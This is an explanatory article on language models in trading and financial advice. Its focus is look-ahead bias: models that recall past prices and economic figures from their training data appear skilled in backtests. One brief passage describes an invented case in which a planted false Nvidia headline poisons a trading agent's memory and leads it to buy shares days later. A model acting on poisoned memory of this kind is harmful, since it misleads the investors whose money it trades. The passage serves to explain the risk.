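# Language models in trading and financial advice: the risks of forecasting from recalled rather than observed data

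## How language models are used to forecast markets and advise investors

A large language model is a computer program, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Since 2023 investors and financial firms have used these models to rate news about companies, place trades and answer questions about money. A model's forecast can rest on evidence that someone gives it, or on an outcome that already appeared in the text it learned from. The difference matters little when a model summarises an annual report, but it matters a lot when a researcher asks for a forecast of a year that is already over, because the model may have recalled a correct answer rather than predicted it.

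### How a language model learns

Developers build a language model by collecting a huge body of text (web pages, books, news archives) and having the program repeatedly predict the next word. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. This process encodes grammar in the weights. It also encodes facts, because predictions of the words after "In September 2008 Lehman Brothers filed for" improve if the weights contain some trace of what happened, but no one chooses which facts are kept.

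A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains no text. Developers usually state a cutoff, but the real one can differ. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading programs, cites an audit in which the real cutoffs of 2026 models were three to six months earlier than the stated ones.

Anything newer has to come in through the prompt, the text that a user or a surrounding program supplies with each request. A prompt can be just a question, or it can include a news article, a table of prices, web search results or a brokerage statement. If a user pastes in a company's 2019 accounts and asks for its revenue, the model can copy the figure from them. Without the accounts, the figure has to come from the weights, and it may be right, wrong or made up. Recall means reproducing a past outcome from the weights,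 with no evidence for it in the prompt. When the prompt includes a document and the weights also hold relevant facts, the answer doesn't show which of them produced it.

### The vocabulary of a trading test

Researchers usually judge a strategy first by a backtest, a simulation of how it would have done on past data. For example, a one-year backtest might show a return of 12% with a volatility of 16%, in a year when safe government bills paid 4% and the stock market returned 10%. Volatility is the usual measure of how widely returns swing. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility, here (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5.

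Most of the strategy's 8 points above the safe rate required no skill. Market exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the market or a common style of stock, such as small companies. Beta measures exposure to the market, and the strategy's beta of 1.2 means it tends to move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. The market earned 6 points above the safe rate, so exposure accounts for 1.2 × 6 = 7.2 of the strategy's 8 points. An investor could have earned those 7.2 points with an index fund and a little borrowing. The remaining 0.8 points are alpha, the return left after accounting for market and style exposures.

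The alpha is 80 basis points a year, where a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. If the strategy replaces its whole portfolio once a month at a cost of 10 basis points each time, it pays 120 basis points a year, so its alpha after costs is minus 40 basis points.

### Turning text into a trading signal

In the simplest use, a language model takes a text about a company, such as a headline, a filing or the transcript of a call with analysts, and outputs a label or score. A fund's separate trading program then buys the stocks with good scores and sells those with bad ones, or a researcher simulates these trades in a backtest.

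*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) made it popular to use ChatGPT to forecast share prices from news headlines. Within weeks of the first version, Fortune (2023) reported that, according to the two University of Florida researchers, ChatGPT could beat the market. Their prompt told ChatGPT to pretend to be a financial expert and to answer YES if a headline was good for a company's share price in the short term, NO if it was bad and UNKNOWN if the effect was uncertain. The researchers scored these answers 1, −1 and 0 and compared the scores with what the share price did next.

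A December 2023 headline reported that the health insurer Cigna had dropped its pursuit of a rival, Humana, and planned a big share buyback. A commercial sentiment tool scored this as good news for Humana. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rated it bad news, explaining that Humana's shares could lose the premium attached to a possible takeover.

The study tested a version of GPT-4 with a training cutoff of September 2021 on headlines from October 2021 to May 2024. This is a post-cutoff test, meaning it uses only dates after the model's training cutoff. The sample had about 159,000 headline observations on 4,123 US companies.

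For news released overnight, a portfolio that bought the YES stocks and sold the NO stocks would have gained from the immediate price reaction on 93% of days. Nobody could have earned that gain by trading on the news, because the researchers measured the reaction from the previous day's close, before the headline came out. A reader could have traded on the drift, the further price movement after the market opened. On the drift, the portfolio gained on 58% of days and averaged 34 basis points a day before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. Most of this return came from selling stocks with bad news, and the effect was stronger in small companies. Prices drifted after reports of insiders trading their own company's shares, but hardly at all after earnings reports.

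The strategy replaced nearly its whole portfolio every day, so trading costs determine whether it is usable. Without them, it gained around 700% over the period. At 10 basis points per round trip (a purchase and the later sale), it still gained more than 100%, but at 20 it lost money. In Lopez-Lira and Tang's April 2024 version, whose data ended in December 2022, the strategy had still returned 50% at a cost of 25 basis points per trade. The comparison is loose because they reworked the study between versions, but the strategy was clearly less profitable in the added seventeen months.

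The Sharpe ratio of the overnight strategy also fell over time, from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang link this decline to the spread of language models. A rating earns money only until the market price reflects it, and as more traders act on the same rating, their orders make the first price after the news reflect more of it. They call the evidence suggestive and say changing market conditions may also have contributed.

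Results that are best just after the stated cutoff and then fade could also mean that some later text slipped into the training data. The two researchers checked for this by comparing GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, over time. GPT-4 did better in the later part of the sample, which does not fit a leak. In an interview for i3 Invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, Lopez-Lira said the basic form of the strategy had probably stopped working already, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

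### Running a trading agent

A trading agent is a program that turns a language model's answers into trading orders. It gives the model prices, headlines and company filings, usually along with the account's current holdings and notes from earlier decisions, and the model returns an instruction specific enough to execute. Software then sends the order to a broker or exchange, in some set-ups only after a person approves it. In Alpha Arena, a public contest described by Ren and colleagues, six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. With every order, a model had to state the amount and the leverage (use of borrowed money), explain its reasons, rate its own confidence and set out when it would close the position.

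FinMem, an early trading agent, uses one model with short-, medium- and long-term memories that fade at different speeds. TradingAgents is organized like an investment firm, with separate copies of a model acting as analysts, researchers who argue for and against a stock, a trader and a risk team. Other programs have the model write formulas for picking stocks, which people can read and backtest before trading on them.

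In a trading agent, unlike a model that only rates headlines, the model also influences how much to buy and when to sell, so a mistake costs more. Memory adds another difficulty, which Ren and colleagues illustrate with an invented case in which someone plants a false headline about an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia. The agent stores a favourable view of the company on day one, then buys 2,000 shares on day three and 1,000 more on day five. By then the headline may no longer be in the prompt.

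### Answering an investor's question

Some investors ask a chatbot questions in ordinary language, sometimes with their account data attached, and get back a few paragraphs of explanation or advice, which they then decide how to use. This use probably reaches the most people. Robinson (2026), in *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, wrote that over 200 million people a month bring personal finance questions to ChatGPT. He has an interest in the figure, as chief technology officer of Plaid, which connects ChatGPT to bank accounts. His examples are about paying off debt and saving for a child's tuition, which don't require a market forecast.

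When a user asks whether to buy a particular stock, the chatbot's information about the company stops at its training cutoff unless it searches the web or receives current data. The information stored in a model's weights can make it look too good in a backtest, but it is out of date in a live conversation, and a fluent answer gives the user little sign of how old it is.

### Products and professional practice in late 2026

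During 2026, consumer products moved from letting chatbots read financial accounts to letting them place trades. In May, OpenAI began a preview in which US subscribers to its Pro plan could connect accounts at more than 12,000 institutions to ChatGPT. The access is read-only, according to Quartz (2026), so ChatGPT can analyse balances and investments but cannot move money. In September, the Indian broker Bajaj Broking (2026) announced a similar connection that lets customers ask ChatGPT about their live holdings, orders and funds. In November, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a plugin that takes orders for cryptocurrencies, stocks and derivatives inside ChatGPT and requires separate approval for each trade, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase ChatGPT Plugin Brings Trading Alongside Portfolio Views* (2026).

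Of these, the US broker Robinhood gives the software the most freedom. Since May, its customers have been able to connect outside agents to a dedicated account through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking AI models to other software (SiliconANGLE, *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents*, 2026). The agent can trade only with the money its owner deposits in that account. Robinhood (2026) also lists as safeguards an instant off switch and order previews "when appropriate", so some orders may have no preview. The Information reports that agents can carry out a strategy without a person approving each transaction. Robinhood does not supervise or audit outside agents, and Pulse 2.0's *Robinhood Launches Agentic Trading And AI Credit Card* notes that customers are responsible for monitoring them.

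By early July, Robinhood's customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts. These belonged to at most about a quarter of one percent of its 27.7 million customers, and The Information found that most of them were experimenting. The numbers may have changed since. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood introduced its own agents for millions of users in late September, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Interactive Brokers (2026), a broker with many active traders, added ChatGPT and Grok to its own agent tools in June and extended them to options and futures.

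Professional firms use language models widely but give them limited autonomy. Nearly half of the firms in a survey covered by Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, have generative AI in production. However, Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise skepticism about banks' claims, because there is no agreed definition of what counts as adoption and no good way to measure the return on the spending.

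Most known examples assist human staff. *Next-gen FX* (Parsons, 2026) reports that banks are using Claude and similar models to build software that quickly answers clients' requests for currency prices. OpenAI worked with Morgan Stanley to develop a version of ChatGPT for financial firms, which competes with a similar product from Anthropic (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*). Even the enthusiastic quantitative investors in *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) present agents as a way for human managers to analyse more investments and risks. The professional traders in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing the danger of a rogue agent and the value of personal relationships, though they have an obvious stake in that answer.

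### Look-ahead bias, old and new

Testing such a system's forecasts on past data can introduce a new form of look-ahead bias, the error of testing a forecast with information that was not yet available on the forecast date. Ordinarily, the bias comes from the data. For example, a database might date a company's results for the last quarter of 2019 as 31 December, although the company published them in February. A backtest that trades on those results in early January uses information that investors did not yet have. Careful researchers deal with this by recording when each item became public and hiding everything published after the simulated date.

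That remedy does not remove what a language model learned in training. Suppose a researcher in 2026 shows a current model one headline from 8 March 2023, in which Silicon Valley Bank announces a loss on a sale of securities and a plan to raise capital, and asks whether the news is good or bad for the shares. The headline was public that day, so the input contains no later information. But regulators closed the bank two days later, and the model's training text almost certainly included many accounts of the collapse. If the model answers "bad", it may have interpreted the headline soundly or recalled the collapse, and a backtest will count the answer as a success either way.

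The effect can appear even when the model has no headline to interpret. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) repeated the headline experiment and also asked the model to predict a stock's direction from the company's name and the date alone. Those answers also predicted the next day's return, with a one-standard-deviation increase corresponding to a return about 13 basis points higher.

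## What language models remember about past markets

The most direct way to find out whether a model recalls a past outcome is to ask it. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) did this in *The Memorization Problem* with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 with a stated training cutoff of October 2023. Their prompts contained only the name of a variable and a date, such as the closing value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, on a given day. GPT-4o had to return its best estimate and a confidence score from 0 to 100. A lucky guess could explain an accurate answer for one date, but not consistent accuracy over hundreds of dates.

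The three researchers then compared GPT-4o's errors on dates before the cutoff with its errors on later dates, for which it could only guess. For the later dates, they falsely told the model that its training data ran to the end of 2025, presumably because it would otherwise have declined to answer.

### Economic figures before and after the cutoff

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers about US unemployment from January 1990 to September 2023 were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points, and its answers about quarterly GDP growth by 0.15 points. They also checked whether each answer fell on the right side of a fixed threshold, such as 2.5% for GDP growth. More than 96% did for each of unemployment, GDP growth, inflation and the ten-year US government bond yield. For dates after the model's training cutoff, the average error rose to 0.26 points for unemployment and 0.95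 for GDP growth, and only 29% to 53% of answers fell on the right side of the threshold, depending on the rate.

The later sample is small, with 17 months for the monthly series and six quarters for GDP. GPT-4o got the direction of GDP growth right in all six quarters, but six observations are too few to prove much. The unemployment error stayed fairly small because the rate moves slowly and an out-of-date figure is rarely far wrong.

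The months after the cutoff might also have been harder to predict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by comparing models with human forecasters from the website Metaculus on general forecasting questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The humans scored 0.232 on questions from before the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on later ones, so the two sets were about equally hard. The models scored 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Each model's error also jumped at its own cutoff, September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. If the world had become less predictable, both models' errors would have risen at the same time.

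A model can do better than chance at questions about past economic outcomes without recalling the answers. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested date-limited models, which learn only from text published before a chosen date, on GDP outcomes they could not know. Given only a date, these models scored up to 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using general expectations about dates and eras. Most modern models scored higher than this at picking out the years of strong growth, so they do recall something, but comparing them with pure chance overstates how much. The paper also found that any benefit from recall in estimates of current-quarter GDP was too small for its data to detect.

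### Indices, single stocks and headlines

Stock indices are a sharper test than unemployment because they change every day. Over 8,488 trading days before the cutoff, GPT-4o's closing values for the S&P 500 were off by 0.61% on average, and they moved in the right direction from one day to the next 81% of the time. The average error was 0.53% for the Dow Jones Industrial Average and 1.80% for the Nasdaq Composite. After the cutoff, the errors were 13% to 20%, and the direction was right 44% to 49% of the time. Nearly all the later answers were too low, because the market had risen and the model's figures had not.

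Forecasting prompts usually include recent prices, which makes the size of the error a poor test of recall. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues supplied the two previous closing values, the S&P 500 error after the cutoff was only 0.64%, since yesterday's close is a good guess at today's. Recall was still evident in the predicted direction, which was right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after it.

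Recall of individual stocks is much patchier. GPT-4o's month-end prices were off by 0.37% on average for Meta and by 36% for Apple. Lopez-Lira and colleagues link the difference to Apple's longer price history, because older data may be scarcer in the training text. Share splits may also explain part of the difference. Many websites restate old prices as though a later split had already happened. Apple split its shares four times in the period, while Meta did not split its shares, and GPT-4o's prices for Apple were too low by 35% on average.

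The researchers also sampled stocks from five size groups. For the decade before the cutoff, the average price error was 3.2% for the largest companies and 15.2% for the smallest. GPT-4o gave the correct direction of the monthly change 80% of the time for the largest companies and 49% for the smallest, so for small companies it recalled the approximate price but did no better than chance on monthly direction. Over the whole period since 1990, the price errors were 11% and 25%, and GPT-4o gave no usable answer to more than a third of the questions about the smallest companies. The effect of age was clearest for monthly changes in US payrolls, where the average error was 66% over the whole period since 1990 and 0.00% over the nine years before the cutoff. Recall is therefore most likely to affect backtests that use well-known companies and the years shortly before the cutoff.

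Prices of well-known assets appear in more news stories, and the training data also contains them as plain tables. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports that T4, a collection of tables that developers use to train models on tabular data, includes daily price records for Netflix and Bitcoin. One row gives Netflix's opening, high, low and closing prices for 19 March 2020, including the closing price that models had to predict in a benchmark.

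Lopez-Lira and colleagues found similar recall of inflation and unemployment in the euro area, Britain, Japan and China, but weaker recall of foreign stock indices. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, misstated the US indices by 2% to 4.5% for dates before its cutoff and by 14% to 18% for dates after it.

GPT-4o could also date the news when shown a single day's front-page headlines from The Wall Street Journal, about nine of them, without the date. For days before the cutoff, it named the right year 98% of the time, the right month and year 90% and the exact day 47%. For later days, it named the right year 29% of the time, and its average error grew from under ten days to more than 400. A model that can date a text may then recall what the market did next, which is one reason removing names and dates from a backtest gives only partial protection.

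### Traces in embeddings

Some investors use a language model's embeddings instead of asking it for an answer. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A researcher can feed these lists into an ordinary statistical model that predicts returns.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether embeddings carry past outcomes as well as meaning. They embedded unfinished sentences that named an economic variable and a date but stopped just before the figure. Then they fitted a regression to the previous five years of embeddings and actual values and used it to predict the next value. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with actual inflation and 0.93 with actual unemployment, compared with 0.33 and 0.39 for a plain five-year average, but they were useless for GDP growth.

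They read this as a sign that the embedding model has tied dates to economic conditions, but this is weaker evidence than the answers to direct questions. Embeddings of the date alone did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.88 for inflation. Neighbouring dates probably get similar embeddings, so the regression may have predicted a value for each month close to the previous month's. That works for inflation, which changes slowly, but not for GDP growth, which is more erratic. Last month's figure would have been harder to beat than a five-year average.

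### Blurred figures and release dates

Language models often recall past data imprecisely, and the errors can themselves bring in later information. In *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model with a cutoff of April 2024, for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The averages for unemployment and inflation were close to the actual figures, at least for recent decades. For GDP growth, Claude's answers followed booms and recessions but missed many of the quarterly swings. GPT-4o had done better, and Crane and colleagues suggest that the difference was due to the model or the prompts.

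Statisticians publish an early estimate of GDP growth and later revise it. Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the revised figures and, separately, for the first estimates, and compared the answers with both published series. When they asked for the revised figure, the answers behaved like a weighted average, with about 59% of the weight on the revised figure and 41% on the first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, 34% of the weight still fell on the revised figure. A model asked to forecast as of early 2009 may therefore rely partly on revisions that statisticians had not yet published.

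Crane and colleagues also looked for blending between quarters. They told Claude to use no data from after the quarter in question, then checked whether its errors correlated with the next quarter's surprise, the gap between actual growth and what professional forecasters had expected. A simple comparison found no link, but after they controlled for current and past growth and for the forecasters' expectations, a positive surprise in the next quarter went with a higher answer for the current one. They call this evidence preliminary.

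An analyst working in 2014 also knew which statistics had come out. For every day in a 60-week period from January 2014, the researchers told Claude to assume it was 5pm on that day and to name the latest month for which a given statistic was available. They counted a day as a failure if more than half of Claude's ten answers named a month whose figure was still unpublished. None of the 13 statistics failed on more than 7% of days, but the failures fell on different days, so at least one statistic failed on 20.2% of days.

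The mistakes were mostly small. For example, the jobs report for December 2014 came out on 9 January, a week later than usual, but Claude's answers treated it as available on the usual date. Overall, Claude cited outdated figures more often than unpublished ones. When Crane and colleagues used a prompt that told it to treat the two mistakes as equally bad, outdated answers about consumer prices almost disappeared, but premature ones increased and overall accuracy fell.

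### Where a model's knowledge ends

Before-and-after comparisons depend on the cutoff, but recall does not stop sharply at one date. Claude's errors on most of the economic series roughly doubled in the year before April 2024. Crane and colleagues suggest that the training text includes less about the time just before the cutoff, because books and academic papers about a period appear months or years after it.

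*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured where the knowledge of 15 models from seven developers ends, using 258 monthly dates from January 2005 to June 2026. Jia gave each model only the date, asked 20 times which way the market then went, and set the model's cutoff at the last month in which more than a tenth of the answers named a direction. Jia excluded three small models as guessing because the directions they named were right no more often than chance. The measured cutoffs of the other twelve ranged from December 2023 to October 2025.

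*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *The Memorization Problem*, tested whether models could recall exact values. Its 2,226 US facts from 1999 to 2026 consist of monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies and Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. For a figure or price, the model chooses among four values spaced about one typical monthly change apart. The researchers excluded the 47% of these numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating last month's value. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers weighted the rate questions to stop a model from scoring well by always choosing "unchanged". With these adjustments, guessing would score about 27%. They date the end of a model's knowledge to the last quarter in which its accuracy stays above the midpoint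 between the guessing score and its own accuracy for 2015 to 2020.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used questions about dated news instead. The table compares some of the three groups' measurements with the dates developers state.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | Jia |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 | Jia |
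| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 | Jia |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | May 2024 | Jia |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Jia |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | First quarter of 2023 | Qian and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |

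Most of the measured cutoffs are earlier than the stated ones, but the size of the gap depends on the questions. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 are closely related and have the same stated cutoff, yet their measured cutoffs are about two and a half years apart. A model can probably name the direction of a change from a faint memory of the event, but needs a much stronger one to pick the exact figure. GPT-4o's knowledge ends in early 2023 by Qian and colleagues' rule, but its payroll figures in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' test were almost exactly right through September 2023. A measured cutoff is an average over many facts, and a model can recall the best-known ones from later months.

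Models do not always report accurately what they remember. When Pęzik and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-120B for its cutoff, it answered September 2021, two years before the date they measured. Qian and colleagues offered each possible answer in two versions, one claiming to know it and one admitting to a guess. GPT-5 answered 76% of the scored questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. For example, it picked the right closing price for Intel in January 2021, $55.51, but as a guess. When GPT-5 marked its answer as a guess, it was right on 75% of facts from before its measured cutoff and 33% of later ones. Two smaller Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, claimed to know about 70% of the facts but got only 36% to 37% of the scored questions right.

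### What a gap of several months does to a test

Suppose a model correctly identifies the market's monthly direction 90% of the time for months it recalls and 50% of the time for other months, so it has no forecasting skill. If its knowledge ends six months before its stated cutoff, a test that starts at the stated cutoff includes no months the model recalls, but is shorter than necessary. With that gap, a test of GPT-5.5 running to June 2026 would cover six months when it could have covered twelve.

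The early end of recall also distorts comparisons with the period before the stated cutoff. If the researcher treats the 24 months before that cutoff as the remembered period, the model recalls only the first 18 and guesses the last six. Its expected accuracy is (18 × 90% + 6 × 50%) / 24 = 80%. Accuracy then appears to fall by 30 points, to 50%, after the cutoff, although the true effect of recall is 40 points.

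The gap does more harm when the model's knowledge extends past the stated cutoff. If it extends three months past, a twelve-month test starting at the cutoff includes three months that the model recalls. With 90% accuracy on those months and 50% on the other nine, its expected accuracy is (3 × 90% + 9 × 50%) / 12 = 60%, so a model with no forecasting skill appears to have some.

Jia found a real case of this kind by testing every model on the same period, February 2025 to June 2026. The models had to date an economic snapshot from its figures alone, and Claude Sonnet 5 got the year right in 11 of 16 answers (69%). But nine of the 17 months fell before the model's measured cutoff. On the eight months after the cutoff, it got the year right three times (38%).

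The cautious choice is to start a test at the later of the stated and measured cutoff dates, plus a margin. Starting at an earlier measured date would add data, but the model may still recall well-known facts from the months in between. The margin is needed because Jia's estimates vary with the method used. Changing the setting that controls how random the answers are moved one model's measured cutoff by four months, and changing the one-tenth threshold moved another's by as much as nine months.

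### Recall that a test does not reveal

A model can recall outcomes without using them in a forecast. Jia gave each model the same economic snapshots with and without the date and asked for hypotheses about the market, each with a predicted direction. Jia then measured how much more often each model predicted a fall in crisis months, such as late 2008, than in calm years. Adding the date widened that difference by 14 to 33 percentage points in all six of the 2026 models. When Jia put a false date on the data, the pessimism of their predictions tended to follow the false date. But adding the date had no detectable effect in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, although both recalled market outcomes better than chance.

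These measurements cover models released between 2024 and mid-2026, and the most detailed work on share prices used GPT-4o, which is now old. Newer models may well recall more. In Jia's test, GPT-5.5 identified the year of nearly every undated snapshot from before 2025, while Llama 3.1 70B did so for 18%.

A model may fail to answer a question about a fact that is still in its weights. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the two previous closing values of a stock index and asked it to "forecast" the next one. For dates before the cutoff, it got the direction right 49% of the time, no better than chance. When they asked directly what the next value was, with the same kind of context, it got the direction right 69% to 81% of the time, depending on the index. A researcher who tried only the forecast wording would have concluded that GPT-4o recalled nothing. They therefore treat every recall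 test as a lower bound on what the model remembers. They also prove that once a model has seen an outcome, no one can tell from its answers what it would have forecast without it.

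## Telling recall from forecasting skill

Someone who tests a language model on past markets wants to know what it would have forecast at the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make this precise by imagining a twin of the model, trained in exactly the same way but only on text published before the date of the forecast. The researcher has only the real model's answer, and the formal argument is about whether anyone can work out the twin's answer from it.

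### Tasks that later events would change

For some tasks, the twin and the real model agree. One example is finding a company's name in a 2007 article about the housing market. Nothing that happened after 2007 changes the name, so Lopez-Lira and colleagues call the task future-invariant.

Now suppose the question is whether the article is optimistic. The twin, trained on text up to 2007, may rate it optimistic. The real model has also learned from accounts of the 2008 financial crisis and may rate it negative. This task is future-variant because the answer depends on what happened later.

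A simple check is to ask whether a human analyst would answer differently after learning what happened next. Sentiment ratings, judgements of importance and forecasts are future-variant, meaning that the answer would change, while names, dates, reported figures and word counts would stay the same. Some tasks look like extraction but involve judgement, such as listing the risks that managers mentioned in a 2007 call with analysts. A model that has learned about the financial crisis may pick out the remarks that turned out to matter. Most uses of language models in trading, including rating headlines, are future-variant.

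### Why neither a right nor a wrong answer helps

Researchers often try to get the twin's answer by instructing the real model, for example to use only information from before 2010. If the model then correctly predicts a market rise, the instruction may have worked and the model may have made a good forecast, or the instruction may have failed and the model may have recalled the rise.

A wrong answer is some evidence that a model did not recall the outcome, since it would presumably have given the outcome if it had. But the model may be imitating old forecasts or commentary in its training text. If told to answer as of early 2008, for example, it could repeat the mistaken forecasts that economists published then, even though its weights hold the outcome.

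The proof generalises this by treating the instruction as an arbitrary change in how the model uses its weights. Suppose the model answers "up". The twin might also have answered "up", or it might have answered "down", and in both cases the model could have the same weights, react to the instruction in the same way and give the same answer. Nobody can tell which case is real, because nobody has trained the twin. The same reasoning applies to every observed answer, so the evidence never rules out any answer the twin might have given. Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the model's output contains "zero information" about the twin's forecast. Trying more prompts or running the same prompt many times does not help.

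### How many new dates a test needs

The proof does not apply to dates after the training cutoff, because the model has no outcomes to recall. Many studies still report accuracy on past dates as their main result and add a small post-cutoff test as a check. If accuracy is similar in both periods, they conclude that recall played no part.

Comparing a model's accuracy on past and new questions is a weak test for recall when there are few new questions. Suppose a model is right on 60% of several thousand past questions, and its true accuracy on new questions is 52%, so recall accounts for eight points. With 50 new questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy (its typical chance error) is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 50), or about 7 points. A standard one-sided test at the 5% level would detect the eight-point gap only about 30% of the time. Otherwise, the researcher might wrongly rule out recall.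 Detecting the gap 80% of the time would take about 240 new questions, which is 20 years of monthly forecasts or 60 years of quarterly ones.

Headlines accumulate much faster than economic statistics, but the formula treats every observation as independent, and a hundred shares that fall on the same bad day do not provide a hundred independent tests. Lopez-Lira and colleagues recommend treating the post-cutoff results as the main finding when the sample is large enough to be conclusive. A smaller sample cannot support a claim about the past.

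### What "zero information" depends on

The proof is valid, but its conclusion is so strong because it assumes so little about the twin, which can have any weights that would produce the answer in question. A real twin would have learned from text that existed at the time, which makes some answers far more likely than others. For example, almost any model trained on earlier news would rate a 2005 headline about a company filing for bankruptcy as bad for the shares. "Good" is still a possible answer under the proof, because some set of weights would produce it.

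The conclusion also covers only which answers are possible, not how probable each one is. Suppose the market rose, and a researcher assumes that an instruction works half the time, that the model otherwise gives the recalled outcome, and that the twin was equally likely to answer "up" or "down". If the model answers "up", the probability that the twin would have answered "up" rises from 50% to 67%. If the model answers "down", the instruction must have worked, so the twin would also have answered "down". The output is now quite informative, but only under assumptions that the researcher cannot check from the output, and a model that imitates old mistakes would violate them.

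Other assumptions let us infer less about the twin but are easier to defend. If recall never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the twin can be no more accurate on past dates than the real model. If the real model was right only 53% of the time, the twin could not have been right 60% of the time. Imitation would break this assumption too. If forecasting skill is stable over time, a post-cutoff test measures average skill, which is mostly what an investor choosing a model needs, but it does not show what the twin would have answered on a particular day in 2012.

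Lopez-Lira and colleagues accept two exceptions, future-invariant tasks and, in principle, models whose internal workings researchers can inspect closely enough to confirm that they are not using later information. A date-limited model trained for the purpose can also stand in for the twin, to the extent that it otherwise resembles the real model.

Researchers can also assume that a model recalls some outcomes better than others, and that they can measure how well it recalls each one. They can then compare its forecasts of outcomes it recalls well with its forecasts of outcomes it does not recall.

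### Measuring recall of one day's return

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built a test on this last assumption in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. The June 2026 version is titled *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. The test used Llama 3.3 70B, which has a stated training cutoff of December 2023.

For each headline, they gave the model only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the next trading day, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model had to answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each of these three words. Lookahead Propensity, or LAP, is the sum of two of them:

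LAP = P(up) + P(down)

If a model gives 0.6 to "up", 0.1 to "down" and 0.3 to "unknown", LAP is 0.7. The difference P(up) − P(down), here 0.5, shows the direction of the recalled move.

Their main example is Kodak, which on 28 July 2020 announced a $765 million US government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. The next day its shares rose by as much as 318%, and trading stopped several times. When the researchers gave Llama only Kodak's name and ticker and the date 29 July 2020, it assigned "up" a probability of about 0.9999, so LAP was almost exactly 1. When they gave it the headline "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", it rated the news good, with a confidence of 1.0.

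As with the Silicon Valley Bank headline, a correct answer does not show whether the model recalled the outcome or inferred it from the headline. The Kodak headline mentions that the share price tripled, so a model with no recall would probably also have rated it good. The test therefore looks for a pattern across thousands of headlines.

LAP varied widely between company-days (one company on one date). The model gave nearly all the probability to "unknown" on about 42% of them, and LAP was at least 0.95 on about 23%. Average LAP peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic dominated the news, then fell to 0.39 in 2021, 0.18 in 2022, 0.016 in 2023 and practically zero in 2024. Most of this fall came before the training cutoff, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a collapse at the cutoff. The early decline fits Qian and colleagues' finding that the same model's recall of exact values faded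 after mid-2021.

High LAP means that a model commits to a direction, but that direction can be wrong. The small Qwen models that greatly overstated their knowledge would probably have high LAP despite little recall. GPT-5 labelled many correct answers as guesses, so it would probably have low LAP even though its recall is strong. Gao and colleagues therefore first checked whether P(up) − P(down) predicted actual returns. In the half of the sample with higher LAP, a one-unit increase in this difference was associated with a 0.31% higher return the next day. They found no detectable relationship in the other half.

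### How recall enters a forecast

The test separates recalling an outcome from using it in a forecast, with two equations:

outcome = μ + ε

forecast = μ + γ × L × ε

Here μ is the true expectation, the best possible forecast from the information available that day. The surprise, ε, is the part of the outcome that nobody could have known. L measures how strongly the model has stored this outcome, from 0 to 1, and the researchers use LAP to measure it. The last quantity, γ, also from 0 to 1, measures how much of what the model has stored gets into its forecasts. If γ is 0, the model forecasts from the text alone, however much it has stored.

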